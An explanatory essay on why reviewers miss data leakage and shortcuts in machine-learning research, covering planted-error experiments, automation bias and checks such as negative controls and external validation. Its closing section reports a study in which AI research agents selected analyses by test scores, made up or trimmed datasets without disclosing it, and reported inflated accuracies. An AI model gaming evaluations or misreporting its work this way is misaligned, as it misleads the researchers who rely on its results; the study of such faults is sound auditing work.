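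Training had a small effect that seems to fade. Some reviewers attended a one-day workshop and others received a self-teaching package. On the next paper, the workshop group found an average of 2.96 of the nine major errors and the self-taught group found 3.14, compared with 2.13 for untrained reviewers. About six months later, the averages were 3.18 and 3.37 against 2.71, and the difference was no longer significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for earlier performance and multiple comparisons. Just after training, reviewers still missed about two thirds of the major errors. A mentoring programme at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, in which new reviewers discussed their first three reviews with one of the journal's best reviewers, made no difference to how editors rated the new reviewers' work.

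Boudreau interprets such experiments more favourably. He argues that peer review filters out bad papers fairly reliably, even if reviewers disagree about how good the better ones are. Only 15 of Baxt's 203 reviewers recommended accepting the invented trial, so a journal would almost certainly have rejected it. This is a reasonable defence of peer review in general. But Baxt's manuscript had 23 errors and looked poor as a whole, whereas a machine learning paper with leakage may be well written and well designed apart from an error in one line of code.

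### How a good result lowers suspicion

Science News' *Journal bias* reports that Leopold, an orthopaedic surgeon at the University of Washington, and his team sent more than 200 reviewers one of two versions of a manuscript, each with the same five subtle errors. In one version the treatment made a difference, and in the other the results were equivocal. Reviewers found an average of 0.41 errors (8%) in the positive version and 0.85 (17%) in the other. They recommended publishing the positive version 97% of the time, compared with 80% for the other. They also scored its methods section higher, though the methods sections were identical.

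An older and much smaller experiment found a similar pattern. In 1977 Mahoney sent behavioural scientists versions of one paper that had different results and contained an internal contradiction. About 31% of reviewers noticed the contradiction when the results supported the paper's hypothesis, and about 71% when they went against it. The study had only 67 reviews across five versions, so Boudreau treats it as a precursor, not a precise estimate.

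In machine learning, high accuracy is the positive result, and leakage tends to produce it. If reviewers behave as Leopold's did, the leaks that inflate a result most also make them least suspicious. A reader who knows what accuracy is plausible may instead treat 99% as a warning. But the four systematic reviews of schizophrenia detection that overlooked leakage suggest that even people who have read dozens of papers on the subject don't reliably react this way.

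A plausible explanation can also end doubts too early. On the pneumonia project, doctors quickly explained why asthma patients were less likely to die, and they were probably right. But if the model had shown that asthma raised the risk, they would have explained that even faster, since asthma damages breathing. When an expert could explain either result, her explanation is little evidence that the result is correct. Ramadan and colleagues' explanation of why a minor eye injury predicts survival also makes sense, but people could have explained an accidental pattern in the codes equally well.

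Authors can also miss problems in their data because they usually analyse it with a particular question in mind. In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) tested this by giving students an invented dataset of body mass index and one day's step count for 1,786 people. One group had to test three hypotheses, for example that women who walked more had a lower body mass index, and to report anything else they could conclude. The other group only had to say what they concluded. Plotting steps against body mass index revealed a picture of a gorilla waving. The odds of finding it were 4.8 times as high in the group without hypotheses.

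The result comes from 33 students and is only just significant (P = 0.034). *The data-hypothesis relationship*, a critical response, also objects that overlooking an irrelevant gorilla is nothing like missing a scientific insight, and compares it to a meteorologist overlooking a gorilla-shaped cloud. In *The data-hypothesis conversation*, Yanai and Lercher reply that they modelled the test on a classic experiment in which people counting basketball passes miss someone in a gorilla suit.

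The objection is fair for discoveries but weaker for errors. A gorilla in a table of health data would be very strong evidence that someone had made up the data. The students with hypotheses often missed it because they could answer their questions without plotting anything. Machine learning researchers can similarly compute an AUC without looking at which patients are in the test set or when each feature was recorded.

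### Knowledge split between two kinds of expert

Catching many of these errors also requires knowledge that few people have in full. Two cardiologists reviewing a paper on heart disease could each notice that the model uses a feature doctors record only after the diagnosis, but both may miss that the data were oversampled before being split. Two statisticians could catch the oversampling but may miss the problem with the feature.

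Shortcuts make this worse, because nobody can test for one without first suspecting it. To suspect that a pneumonia network is recognising hospitals rather than disease, someone has to know that pneumonia is far more common in one hospital's X-rays than in another's, and that a network can tell the hospitals apart. A radiologist may know only the first fact, and an engineer only the second.

Experiments that change who reviews a paper suggest that the kind of expertise matters. Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007, *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*) randomly added a statistician to the clinical reviewers of some papers at a Spanish medical journal. According to Boudreau, revised papers gained 5.5 points more with a statistician than without one on a 36-item scale of reporting quality (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7). The gain was modest, since the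 average starting score was 84.5. Giving the clinical reviewers a checklist instead had almost no effect. Boudreau notes that the papers with a statistician also had one more reviewer, so extra attention may explain part of the gain.

A 2025 trial at three journals of the *BMJ* group had librarians who specialise in literature searches help review articles that summarise other studies. The revised papers did not report their searches significantly better, and the researchers concluded that the librarians had made no measurable difference. Boudreau disagrees, because papers assigned to a librarian were 13.8 percentage points more likely to be rejected at the first decision. His reading seems better. If librarians exposed the weakest papers and editors rejected them, the researchers' measure of quality left those papers out.

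Small differences in expertise also affect how reviewers judge work. In an experiment that Boudreau and coauthors published in 2016, a university randomly assigned medical researchers to score short research proposals. Reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it almost a point lower than those whose work was furthest from it (the standard deviation of scores for the same proposal was 1.7). Boudreau and coauthors think that close experts see more of the flaws, but the experiment cannot confirm this because nobody knows how good the proposals really were.

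Evidence is mixed on whether training in methods improves reviewing. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* cites data showing that editors give higher ratings to reviewers with a background in statistics or epidemiology. But *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007), which covered 306 reviewers and 2,856 reviews, found that formal training in statistics did not predict higher ratings. Ratings are also a weak measure of whether reviewers catch errors, because an editor who misses an error will not mark a reviewer down for missing it too.

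### The effort of checking

An expert who has the knowledge to catch an error may not use it if checking a result takes much more work than accepting it. Researchers in health informatics use the term "verification complexity" for the mental effort needed to confirm that a machine's output is correct. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera proposed it as an explanation for automation bias.

Being too busy may not explain why people miss these errors, though it had been the usual explanation. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, links complacency to doing several tasks at once, when manual work competes with the automated task for a person's attention. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Coiera and colleagues tested whether harder tasks and interruptions increase automation bias. Participants prescribed drugs with software that sometimes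 gave wrong alerts or failed to flag errors. They followed wrong alerts and missed unflagged errors, but contrary to the researchers' expectations, neither harder tasks nor interruptions changed how often this happened.

This counts against the simple rule that harder tasks produce more automation bias, but it is compatible with the idea that the effort of checking matters, separately from the difficulty of the task. In related prescribing experiments, participants looked up fewer drug references when they had software support, and those who spent less time on the references made more errors. They could have checked in both easy and hard cases, but often did not. Lyell, Coiera and colleagues report that attempts to get people to verify more have had little success, so this explanation has not yet led to a reliable remedy.

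*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites evidence that automation bias is strongest in ambiguous or rare cases, under time pressure, and when software lets people accept an answer without giving a reason. It also describes an experiment in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work easier, even when they changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases.

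Machine learning findings are hard to verify by this standard. A reader can accept an AUC of 0.95 in a second, but confirming it may take days of work with someone else's code. Authors can check it more easily because they already have everything running, but they also have the most reason to be pleased with the number.

### From an objection to a correction

A reviewer who has recognised an error still has to report it and persuade someone to act. Reviewers are mostly unpaid and anonymous, so one who spends a week rerunning an analysis gets little more credit than one who spends two hours reading. Paying reviewers may not change this. In two experiments that Boudreau describes, journals offered $100 for meeting a deadline or $250 for completing a review. Each offer increased participation by about eight percentage points, but neither measurably changed the reviewers' judgements. In both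 experiments, however, the journals paid reviewers for finishing a review, not for finding errors.

What happens next depends on the editor and the journal. In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon reported that he had sent versions of a fake cancer paper with elementary flaws to 304 open-access journals, and that 157 had accepted it. Boudreau sees this as a reason to worry about how some journals are run and make money. More reputable journals can also reject few papers after review. The journal in Cobo's experiment rejected only 16 of 115, so its reviewers mainly influenced how authors revised their work.

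Rejection also corrects fewer errors than it seems to. If a reviewer rejects a paper because it looks weak but doesn't identify the leakage in it, the authors can submit it to another journal with the leakage still there. Rejection protects the first journal's readers, but the authors learn only about the errors that reviewers report. The high rejection rates in the planted-error experiments therefore do not make up for the low detection rates.

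Citations can reward unreliable results. An early version of the Princeton University survey cites research showing that papers whose results do not replicate tend to attract more citations than those whose results do. Other researchers who build on an inflated result then have their own reason to hope it holds.

### Growing pains or a lasting limit

A more hopeful explanation for much of this is that few experts have learned to look for leakage, and that they will get better at catching it as their fields gain experience. On their Princeton University project page, Kapoor and Narayanan describe science based on machine learning as immature and write that errors are to be expected until good practices are better established.

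Many of the errors fit this account. Testing a model on its own training data is a basic mistake, and it should become rarer as more scientists take machine learning courses and use software that splits the data for them. Cobo's experiment, which added statisticians to the review process, also suggests that a field can improve its reviews by bringing in people with knowledge it lacks.

Two reviews on the Princeton list give no sign that these errors are becoming less common. A 2012 review of medical papers found that 27 of 71 (38%) had no separate test set, and another in 2023 found the same fault in 27 of 65 (42%). The reviews covered different kinds of study, so they don't rule out improvement. Computer security researchers are much closer to being methods experts than most doctors are, yet their field had a higher rate of pitfalls than most of the fields with a known rate. Narayanan, a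 computer scientist, writes that he has had several such failures in his own applied work and expects to have more.

The results of the planted-error experiments are even harder to attribute to a young field's inexperience. Medical researchers had been running randomised trials for about half a century by 1998, yet the *BMJ*'s reviewers found only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in its manuscripts, even though the errors were visible in the text. Experience alone is therefore unlikely to make reviewers reliable.

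Counting faulty papers year by year would not fully show whether reviewers are getting better at spotting leaks, because better software could reduce the number of leaks without changing the detection rate. A more informative experiment would plant leaks in machine learning papers and vary both the reviewers' experience and whether they get only the text or the code and data as well. None of the experiments described here did this. If experienced reviewers with the code and enough time found most of the leaks, inexperience and poor access would be the main causes of missed errors. If they still missed two thirds, the main cause would be that reviewers have trouble recognizing leaks even under those conditions.

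Audits could add to this by applying the same criteria to random samples of papers from each year and recording the type of error. If the problem is temporary inexperience, textbook errors should become rarer first. The early version of the Princeton survey describes leakage as ranging from textbook errors to open research problems, such as judging which cases in a dataset are independent. Teaching can't prevent the latter until someone solves those problems. Most likely, elementary errors will decline and the remaining ones will be harder to find on average.

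## Checks that find what reading misses

A reader who can't tell from a paper whether its result is sound can often find out by changing one part of the analysis and checking whether the accuracy holds or drops as it should. A model that really detects a lung disease in X-rays should still work at another hospital, and it should fail if someone removes the lungs from the images. Researchers have several standard checks of this kind, each of which catches only some errors.

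### Rerunning the analysis

The most basic check is to run a paper's code on its data and compare the output with the reported numbers. This can reveal a mistyped figure, an unreported step or a result that depended on a lucky random seed, but matching numbers show only that the paper correctly reports what the program did. A program that selects features using all the data, including the test set, will produce the same inflated accuracy when it is rerun. On their Princeton University project page, Kapoor and Narayanan reject defining reproducibility as getting the same numbers from the same code and data, because even a result caused by a bug would qualify.

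Rerunning an analysis is more useful as a starting point for testing corrections. Someone with a working copy can see the order of the steps, correct a suspicious one and run everything again. Kapoor and Narayanan overturned the civil war findings this way. This takes a methods expert and authors who share their work. Of the 61 papers on COVID-19 imaging that Roberts and colleagues reviewed in detail, only 13 had published code, and only seven of those included the trained model.

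### Simple baselines

A baseline is a simple method scored on the same data and in the same way as the model. If 7% of patients have a disease, a program that never diagnoses it is right 93% of the time, so a model with 93% accuracy is no more accurate than that program. Other common baselines are the average outcome of similar cases, logistic regression and the formula a field already uses. The single neuron that matched the aftershock network was also a baseline.

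A baseline shows how much of a score comes from easy patterns, but it may not expose leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan note that leakage affects logistic regression as well as complex models, so the scores of both can be too high. A baseline built from a suspected shortcut reveals more. Zech and colleagues learned a great deal about their pneumonia network by ranking patients by hospital alone, but they first had to suspect that the hospital was a shortcut.

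Comparing a result with earlier research can also reveal errors. One paper claimed to predict hit songs with 97% accuracy, although previous studies had found hits hard to predict. Kapoor and Narayanan traced the result to leakage, as they report in *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* on AI Snake Oil.

Sometimes researchers can estimate the best accuracy that any model could reach. Chemists measure the success of a reaction by its yield, the amount of product as a percentage of the theoretical maximum. *When Yield Prediction Does Not Yield Prediction* (Voinarovska, Kabeshov and colleagues, 2023) compared repeated records of the same reactions in large databases and found that the reported yields had a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. A model's typical error on such records can't be much smaller than that, so a paper that reports an error of five points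 on them probably contains a mistake. Yields from reactions run on a single set of equipment are less noisy and allow better predictions.

### Negative controls

In a laboratory, a negative control repeats the experiment without the ingredient that should cause the effect. If the effect appears anyway, something else must be causing it. In machine learning, researchers replace the information that should matter with noise, repeat the analysis and compare the scores. The EEG recordings from a watermelon and the cancer analysis that used only genera with no reads were both negative controls.

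A dispute in chemistry shows that such a control can reveal a lot but has to be interpreted carefully. In *Predicting Reaction Performance in C–N Cross-Coupling Using Machine Learning*, Ahneman, Estrada and colleagues (2018) used a random forest to predict the yields of a palladium-catalysed reaction common in drug making. They had data on 3,955 reactions, nearly every combination of 15 starting materials, 22 additives, four catalysts and three bases. For each reaction, the model received 120 features calculated from quantum mechanics, such as how the molecules vibrate and how charge is distributed in them. The random forest predicted yields much better than linear regression did.

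Kangway Chuang and Michael Keiser of the University of California, San Francisco, read an early online version. According to UCSF's *Training computers to think more like scientists* (2019), Chuang found flaws in key graphs and tables within days, and the two helped the authors fix minor bugs in their code. They then ran a control that the authors had not run, replacing each molecule's chemical features with random numbers and training the same kind of model.

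A model given random numbers performed almost as well as one that used chemistry, Chemistry World reports. Chuang and Keiser (2018) concluded in *Comment on "Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning"* that the original tests could not distinguish the two models.

#### Why random numbers worked

The random numbers carried no chemical information, but each molecule kept the same numbers throughout, so the numbers identified it. Each additive appears in about 180 reactions (15 × 4 × 3). If a researcher randomly puts 70% of the reactions into the training set, it will include about 126 of the reactions for each additive. The model can learn that the additive with certain numbers usually gives a low yield, then use this to predict the remaining 54 reactions without any information about the molecule's chemistry. If Chuang and Keiser had drawn new random numbers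 for every reaction, the numbers would no longer have identified the molecules, and the model could have done no better than guessing the average yield.

Keiser told UCSF that chemical features might still affect the outcome, and that the study had only failed to prove that they did.

The original team accepted that random controls were important but defended its model. Estrada, Ahneman and colleagues (2018), in their *Response to Comment*, reported that the chemical features gave significantly better predictions for molecules outside the training data. A barcode should help little with those molecules, since the model has never seen it. Olexandr Isayev, a chemist who was on neither team, told Chemistry World that the truth was probably somewhere in between.

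#### What later tests found

The Princeton laboratory that developed the original model later tested it more strictly. In *Predicting Reaction Yields via Supervised Learning*, Żurański, Martinez Alvarado and colleagues (2021) held out all reactions with one additive, trained the model on the rest, and repeated this for each of the 22 additives. They compared the model with a barcode version and with the average yield of otherwise identical reactions.

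The chemical features outperformed the barcodes, but by only 2 to 6% (95% confidence interval). Żurański and colleagues write that a gain of this size doesn't make the model more useful for prediction. The model's typical error ranged from 5 to 25 percentage points, depending on the additive. On a second dataset, with 740 reactions and 37 alcohols, nine methods, including both baselines, performed about equally well. The critics were therefore right that the published test was too easy, although the model had learned some chemistry, as its authors claimed.

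The laboratory also scrambled the features of one ingredient at a time to find out which ingredients' chemistry the predictions depended on. Only scrambling the additives' features made the predictions clearly worse. The most informative feature described one carbon atom in the additive, and additives with a hydrogen atom on that carbon tended to stop the reaction. This pattern suggested a mechanism, which laboratory experiments then supported. The researchers admit that chemists might have found the mechanism without the model.

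The dataset is still a standard test. In *Yield Smarter, Not Harder*, Ismail, Landrum and Riniker (2026) compared features of different complexity on it and on three other datasets, using random splits. On the original data, quantum features gave an average error of 3.3 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for a list of the fragments in each molecule, which takes little compute to produce. On two of the other datasets, quantum features had no advantage over features that need little compute, and on the third their advantage was 0.2 points. Features that only identified the molecules did worst, though still surprisingly well. Ismail and colleagues want such papers to be required to include a comparison with baselines that need little compute.

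Some models pass the control clearly. In *Probing machine learning models based on high throughput experimentation data* (2024), chemists predicted which catalysts would work for a given starting material. They used a separate model for each of five starting materials, after failing to predict results for new ones. With random features, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes) was about 0.5, the same as guessing. With quantum features, it was 0.73 to 0.80 for three of the starting materials and a little under 0.7 for the other two. Passing the control showed that the models used chemistry, but not that they would work for other starting materials.

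*Adversarial Controls for Scientific Machine Learning* (Chuang and Keiser, 2018) recommends such controls to experimental scientists in general. Keiser puts the idea as three questions in a set of lecture slides, *the logic of exclusions* (2019). Does the model make scientific sense? Is a confounding variable driving the prediction? Does the model break when someone removes what matters?

A negative control can rule out only the explanation it was built to test, and it can't show whether a feature is legitimate. For example, replacing the blood pressure drugs in the 2018 hypertension model with random numbers would lower the model's accuracy, but so would replacing a legitimate predictor.

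### Permutation tests

A permutation test uses the same idea on the labels. The researcher shuffles them among the cases, which breaks any real connection between features and outcome, then repeats the analysis. After hundreds of shuffles, the researcher counts how often the shuffled data did at least as well as the real data:

p = (1 + b) / (1 + m)

Here m is the number of shuffles and b is the number that matched or beat the real score. If none of 999 shuffles did, p is 1/1,000, and luck is a poor explanation for the result.

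Whether the test reveals a leak depends on when the shuffling takes place. Take the textbook simulation in which selecting 100 measurements of pure noise on all the data produced an estimated error of 3% instead of 50%. A researcher could shuffle the labels at two different points:

| When the researcher shuffles | Expected error with shuffled labels | How the 3% error looks |
|---|---|---|
| After selecting the 100 measurements | About 50% | Highly significant, so the leak stays hidden |
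| Before selecting them, repeating the selection each time | About 3% | No better than with random labels, so the leak is exposed |

In the first version, the leak happens before the shuffle. The chosen measurements match the real labels by luck but not the shuffled ones, so the comparison makes a false finding look well supported. In the second version, the faulty step runs again after each shuffle and can pick measurements that match the shuffled labels by luck. A permutation test therefore has to repeat every step that used the labels, including any choice of settings based on test scores. An outsider who receives a table of features the authors have already selected can't run it properly.

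The researcher also has to shuffle the right units. Suppose someone has cut each EEG recording into 60 pieces and scattered them across the training and test sets. Shuffling the labels of individual pieces hides the leak again, because pieces of the same recording no longer reliably share a label, so recognising the recording doesn't help and accuracy falls to chance. If the researcher instead shuffles labels between whole recordings, so that all pieces of a recording keep a common label, the model can still benefit from recognising the recording, and accuracy well above chance reveals the leak.

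Even a perfectly run permutation test misses shortcuts and illegitimate features. Hospital markings and discharge codes predict the labels in the data, and shuffling the labels breaks that connection as it would any other. The test can show that a model has found a pattern, but people have to judge whether the pattern supports the scientific claim.

### External validation

In external validation, the researcher freezes the model, tests it on cases from outside the original data and compares its accuracy with the published figure. This exposes shortcuts that exist only in the original data. It also exposes overfitting and most faults in the original split, because the new cases were used in neither the training nor the split. Yet 47 of the 61 papers reviewed by Roberts and colleagues reported only internal tests.

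#### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek, Su-In Lee and colleagues at the University of Washington published an audit of networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They suspected that the networks relied on an extreme shortcut, recognising which collection an X-ray came from. If all the X-rays with COVID-19 come from one collection and all those without it from another, a network can get every answer right this way. Statistical corrections don't help, because in such data the diagnosis and the collection always match.

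The team trained networks the way the published papers had. Because training is partly random, the same instructions can produce many different networks, so the team built and audited hundreds, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The networks did very well on held-back X-rays from the original data. But their accuracy fell by half on X-rays from an outside source, according to the Allen School (2021), the university's computer science school.

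The team then trained networks on the second dataset, which should have contained fewer such shortcuts because all its images came from one region. Those networks did similarly badly on outside data.

External validation had shown that the networks failed but not why. Using heatmaps and image-generating networks, the researchers saw that the predictions depended on text markers, the patient's position and the corners of the image. Heatmaps were unreliable for finding unknown shortcuts in the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, but the Washington team already knew that something was wrong and looked at many images. Janizek told the Allen School that such a system might appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays.

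These results cover networks from the first year of the pandemic. DeGrave thought doctors rarely if ever relied on the networks, since hospitals usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

#### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, sold hundreds of American hospitals a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program is a form of logistic regression, which Epic developed and validated on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model was proprietary, so outsiders could not rerun that work, but a hospital that used the program could compare its scores with what happened to patients.

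*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of them. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63.

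Part of the gap may come from how the two teams set up the test. The Michigan researchers left out scores from after a clinician had intervened, when a warning is of little use, and they defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of them accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but argues that billing codes alone are an imprecise way to identify sepsis and its onset, and are not clinically meaningful. Which definition matters is a medical question. Because the patients and the definition both changed, the two AUCs don't show how much each contributed to the gap.

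A later study found that the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). The 0.63 was measured on one version at one health system, so it is a poor guide to the model's performance at other hospitals or in later versions.

#### What external data cannot show

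In chemistry, Voinarovska and colleagues similarly got unsatisfactory results when they trained models on reactions from American patents and tested them on other collections of the same type of reaction. They suspect noisy data and inadequate descriptions of the molecules rather than a leak. A drop in accuracy on new data is a reason to investigate, but the original result may still hold for the population it came from.

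A model with a serious fault can also pass external validation. DeGrave gives the example of a network that infers COVID-19 partly from signs of old age. If older patients are more likely to have the disease at every hospital, the network will do well everywhere without detecting lung damage. The hypertension model would also do well at any hospital that records prescriptions.

External data are expensive, and in some fields they don't exist. Researchers who study civil wars, for example, have only one historical record to work from. A cheaper substitute is to have someone else hold the test set. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that in modelling competitions, an impartial third party keeps the test cases hidden from contestants until the competition ends. In most research, the person building the model has all the data from the start, which is how leakage often occurs. A locked test set prevents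 authors from tuning on it, but it will still contain any shortcut present in the original data.

### Structured disclosure

Researchers can also make errors easier to see by answering standard questions about their work. Kapoor and Narayanan designed the model info sheet for this purpose. It has 21 questions, based on their eight types of leakage, and authors must argue precisely why each type is absent. For example, they must list the features and use knowledge of the subject to justify including each one. If an author writes that the discharge codes were available at admission, any hospital doctor can refute the claim.

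According to the Princeton University page, the sheets would have let someone detect the leakage in all four civil war papers. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the sheets cover only leakage, that authors can still give false answers, and that an outsider can verify the answers only if the analysis can be rerun.

REFORMS, a checklist that 19 researchers from several disciplines released in 2023, is broader. Its 32 items are for authors, referees and journals, and cover errors of interpretation as well as mistakes in the analysis. AI Snake Oil gives the example of authors who call a model suitable for clinical use without evidence that it works outside the conditions they tested. Other papers don't state the uncertainty of their results, or don't define exactly what they are predicting, which was the point in dispute over sepsis. The checklist's creators say it is far from enough to solve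 these problems.

There is still no good evidence that either form has changed practice. There is reason to expect only modest effects, because reminding reviewers about checklists, or giving them one, did little to improve medical papers. Authors don't reliably meet such standards on their own either. Roberts and colleagues applied an existing checklist for AI in medical imaging to deep learning papers, and 110 of the 215 they excluded failed at least three items they treated as mandatory. The checklist only came out in 2020, so many authors may not have known about it.

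A trial could test whether info sheets work. A journal could ask a random half of its authors to complete one, then have methods experts rerun the analyses in all the papers and count the cases of data leakage. If the sheets work, authors who complete them should submit fewer faulty papers, or reviewers should catch more of the faulty ones.

### Where domain knowledge remains necessary

A methods expert can rerun code, shuffle labels and fit a baseline in a field she knows little about, but judging whether a feature is legitimate requires a domain expert.

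Designing several of the checks also requires domain experts. Someone has to know that reactions with the same additive are related before holding them out together, and that a hospital's mix of patients matters before choosing another hospital for the test. In the sepsis case, computation alone could not have determined when a patient's sepsis began.

The table gives rough costs, assuming that the authors share their code and data where a check requires them.

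| Check | Errors it can expose | Errors it can miss | Cost | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the original analysis | Wrong figures, unreported steps, lucky seeds | Any error written into the code | Hours to days | Methods |
| Simple baseline | Needless complexity, scores that only look high | Leakage that helps both models | Hours | Methods, plus domain knowledge to pick a suspected shortcut |
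| Negative control | Accuracy that doesn't come from the claimed source | Illegitimate features, causes nobody thought to test | Hours to days | Both |
| Permutation test | Luck, feature selection or tuning on test data | Shortcuts, illegitimate features, leaks from before the shuffle | Hundreds of reruns | Methods, plus domain knowledge of which cases are related |
| External validation | Overfitting, faulty splits, shortcuts found in one source | Shortcuts and illegitimate features found everywhere | Weeks to years if someone must collect new data | Both |
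| Info sheet or checklist | Undisclosed steps, features without a justification | False answers, errors the authors don't recognise | Hours to complete, days to verify | Both |

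## Errors in research done by AI systems

The scientists who made the errors described so far chose the data, directed the analysis and read the results themselves. An AI scientist system, software built on language models, does most of this with little human help. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example, The AI Scientist. This system proposes ideas in a branch of machine learning, discards those too close to published work, writes and runs code to test the rest, and then writes a paper and reviews it.

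One AI system's developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference in 2025, after picking the most promising output at each stage. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. They scored one of the three papers above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the developers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

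There seems to be no reliable count of how much research AI systems now produce, but single runs give an idea of the scale. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 166 machine learning papers in 417 hours, for about $1,120 each. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of AI agents (language models that use tools and work in a loop) a short description of a topic or field and told them to make progress. Within weeks, the agents had produced more notes, drafts and proofs than the two researchers could review in several months.

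Gusev and Bernal Neira also describe how, in September 2026, about ten thousand OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Writing the proof in a form that a computer could check took another 17 hours. There is no such check for a claim that a model predicts well, so errors in machine learning research are harder to rule out.

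### Two systems and an invented task

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults that are also common in human research. They invented a task for the test because a published dataset might have been in the language models' training data. Each case is a row of coloured shapes, labelled "accept" or "reject" according to a hidden rule. For example, the rule might be to accept only rows with exactly three triangles, a red shape in fourth place and an even number of squares. The systems had to devise a method for predicting the labels, test it and write a paper.

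#### Choosing datasets and measures

In the first test, the systems had to choose four of 20 datasets to evaluate their method on. The datasets had random names and appeared in random order, each with the best score that earlier methods had supposedly achieved. Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it chose any, regardless of difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 tended to choose easy datasets when it could see the earlier scores, which were higher on easier datasets. In that case, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it could not see the scores.

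Another test offered two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colours. Luo and colleagues corrupted some test labels so that one of the measures came out lower, then checked whether the systems reported only the higher one. They found no clear sign of this, and both systems' reporting seems to have been careless rather than biased. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs in which the instructions listed it first, including the ten in which it was the lower of the two. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs and used others, such as the training loss, without being asked to.

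#### Using the test data

Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels to check whether the systems looked at the test data. Even a model that applied the hidden rule perfectly would be marked wrong on the flipped labels, so it should score about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the test labels had leaked. The researchers also told the systems that the best earlier method had reached exactly this ceiling.

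Neither system peeked at the test data, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs and 97% in a fourth. Its code showed that in five runs, including these four, it had used only part of the data or made up a new dataset, which it did not always mention in its papers. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and disclosed it in neither paper. In its logs, it gave faster training as the reason for one of the new datasets. Someone who read only the papers with perfect scores would have seen a method that appeared to raise the best known accuracy from 80% or 70% to 100%.

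#### Choosing results by their test scores

A system that tries several analyses should choose which one to develop and report using the training data and validation data, a part of the dataset set aside for such decisions, and not the test data. Luo and colleagues took 20 projects with five candidate analyses each and recorded which candidate each system preferred. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before.

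| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed scores | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each column covers 200 choices. With the scores reversed, The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst candidate almost half the time.

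Roth made this mistake by choosing model configurations based on their test scores, which inflated the AUC. Automation can make it worse because a system can try many candidates. Suppose every candidate has a true accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing, and the test set has 1,000 cases. Each score then has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points from chance alone. If the scores are independent, the best of five candidates will average about 52%, and the best of 100 about 54%.

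Both systems had this fault because the component that ranks the candidates also received their test scores. Developers could withhold those scores, but until they do, every paper from either system may have the same fault.

### What an automated auditor could find

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the four faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. They told the model how to recognise the fault and asked for a yes or no answer. They gave it either the paper alone or the paper with the code and the logs of everything the system had done.

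| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Detection rate with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused measures | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

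Guessing would give 50%, so the paper alone barely helped this auditor. In the journal version, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) added a fifth fault, undisclosed changes to the dataset, and reported overall accuracies of 53.7% and 81.5%.

None of these figures measures how often people catch errors. A methods expert might notice clues that the language model missed, or might do worse when reading thousands of lines of logs. The auditor also knew which fault to look for, which reviewers usually don't.

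The poor result for leakage may be weak evidence about the auditor's skill. The two systems had not produced any leakage of their own, so Luo and colleagues planted it by editing the code and logs. They don't mention editing the papers, and if the papers were unchanged, nothing in the text could have revealed the leakage. The comparison is therefore better evidence about whether the auditor could see the errors than about how well it could recognise them.

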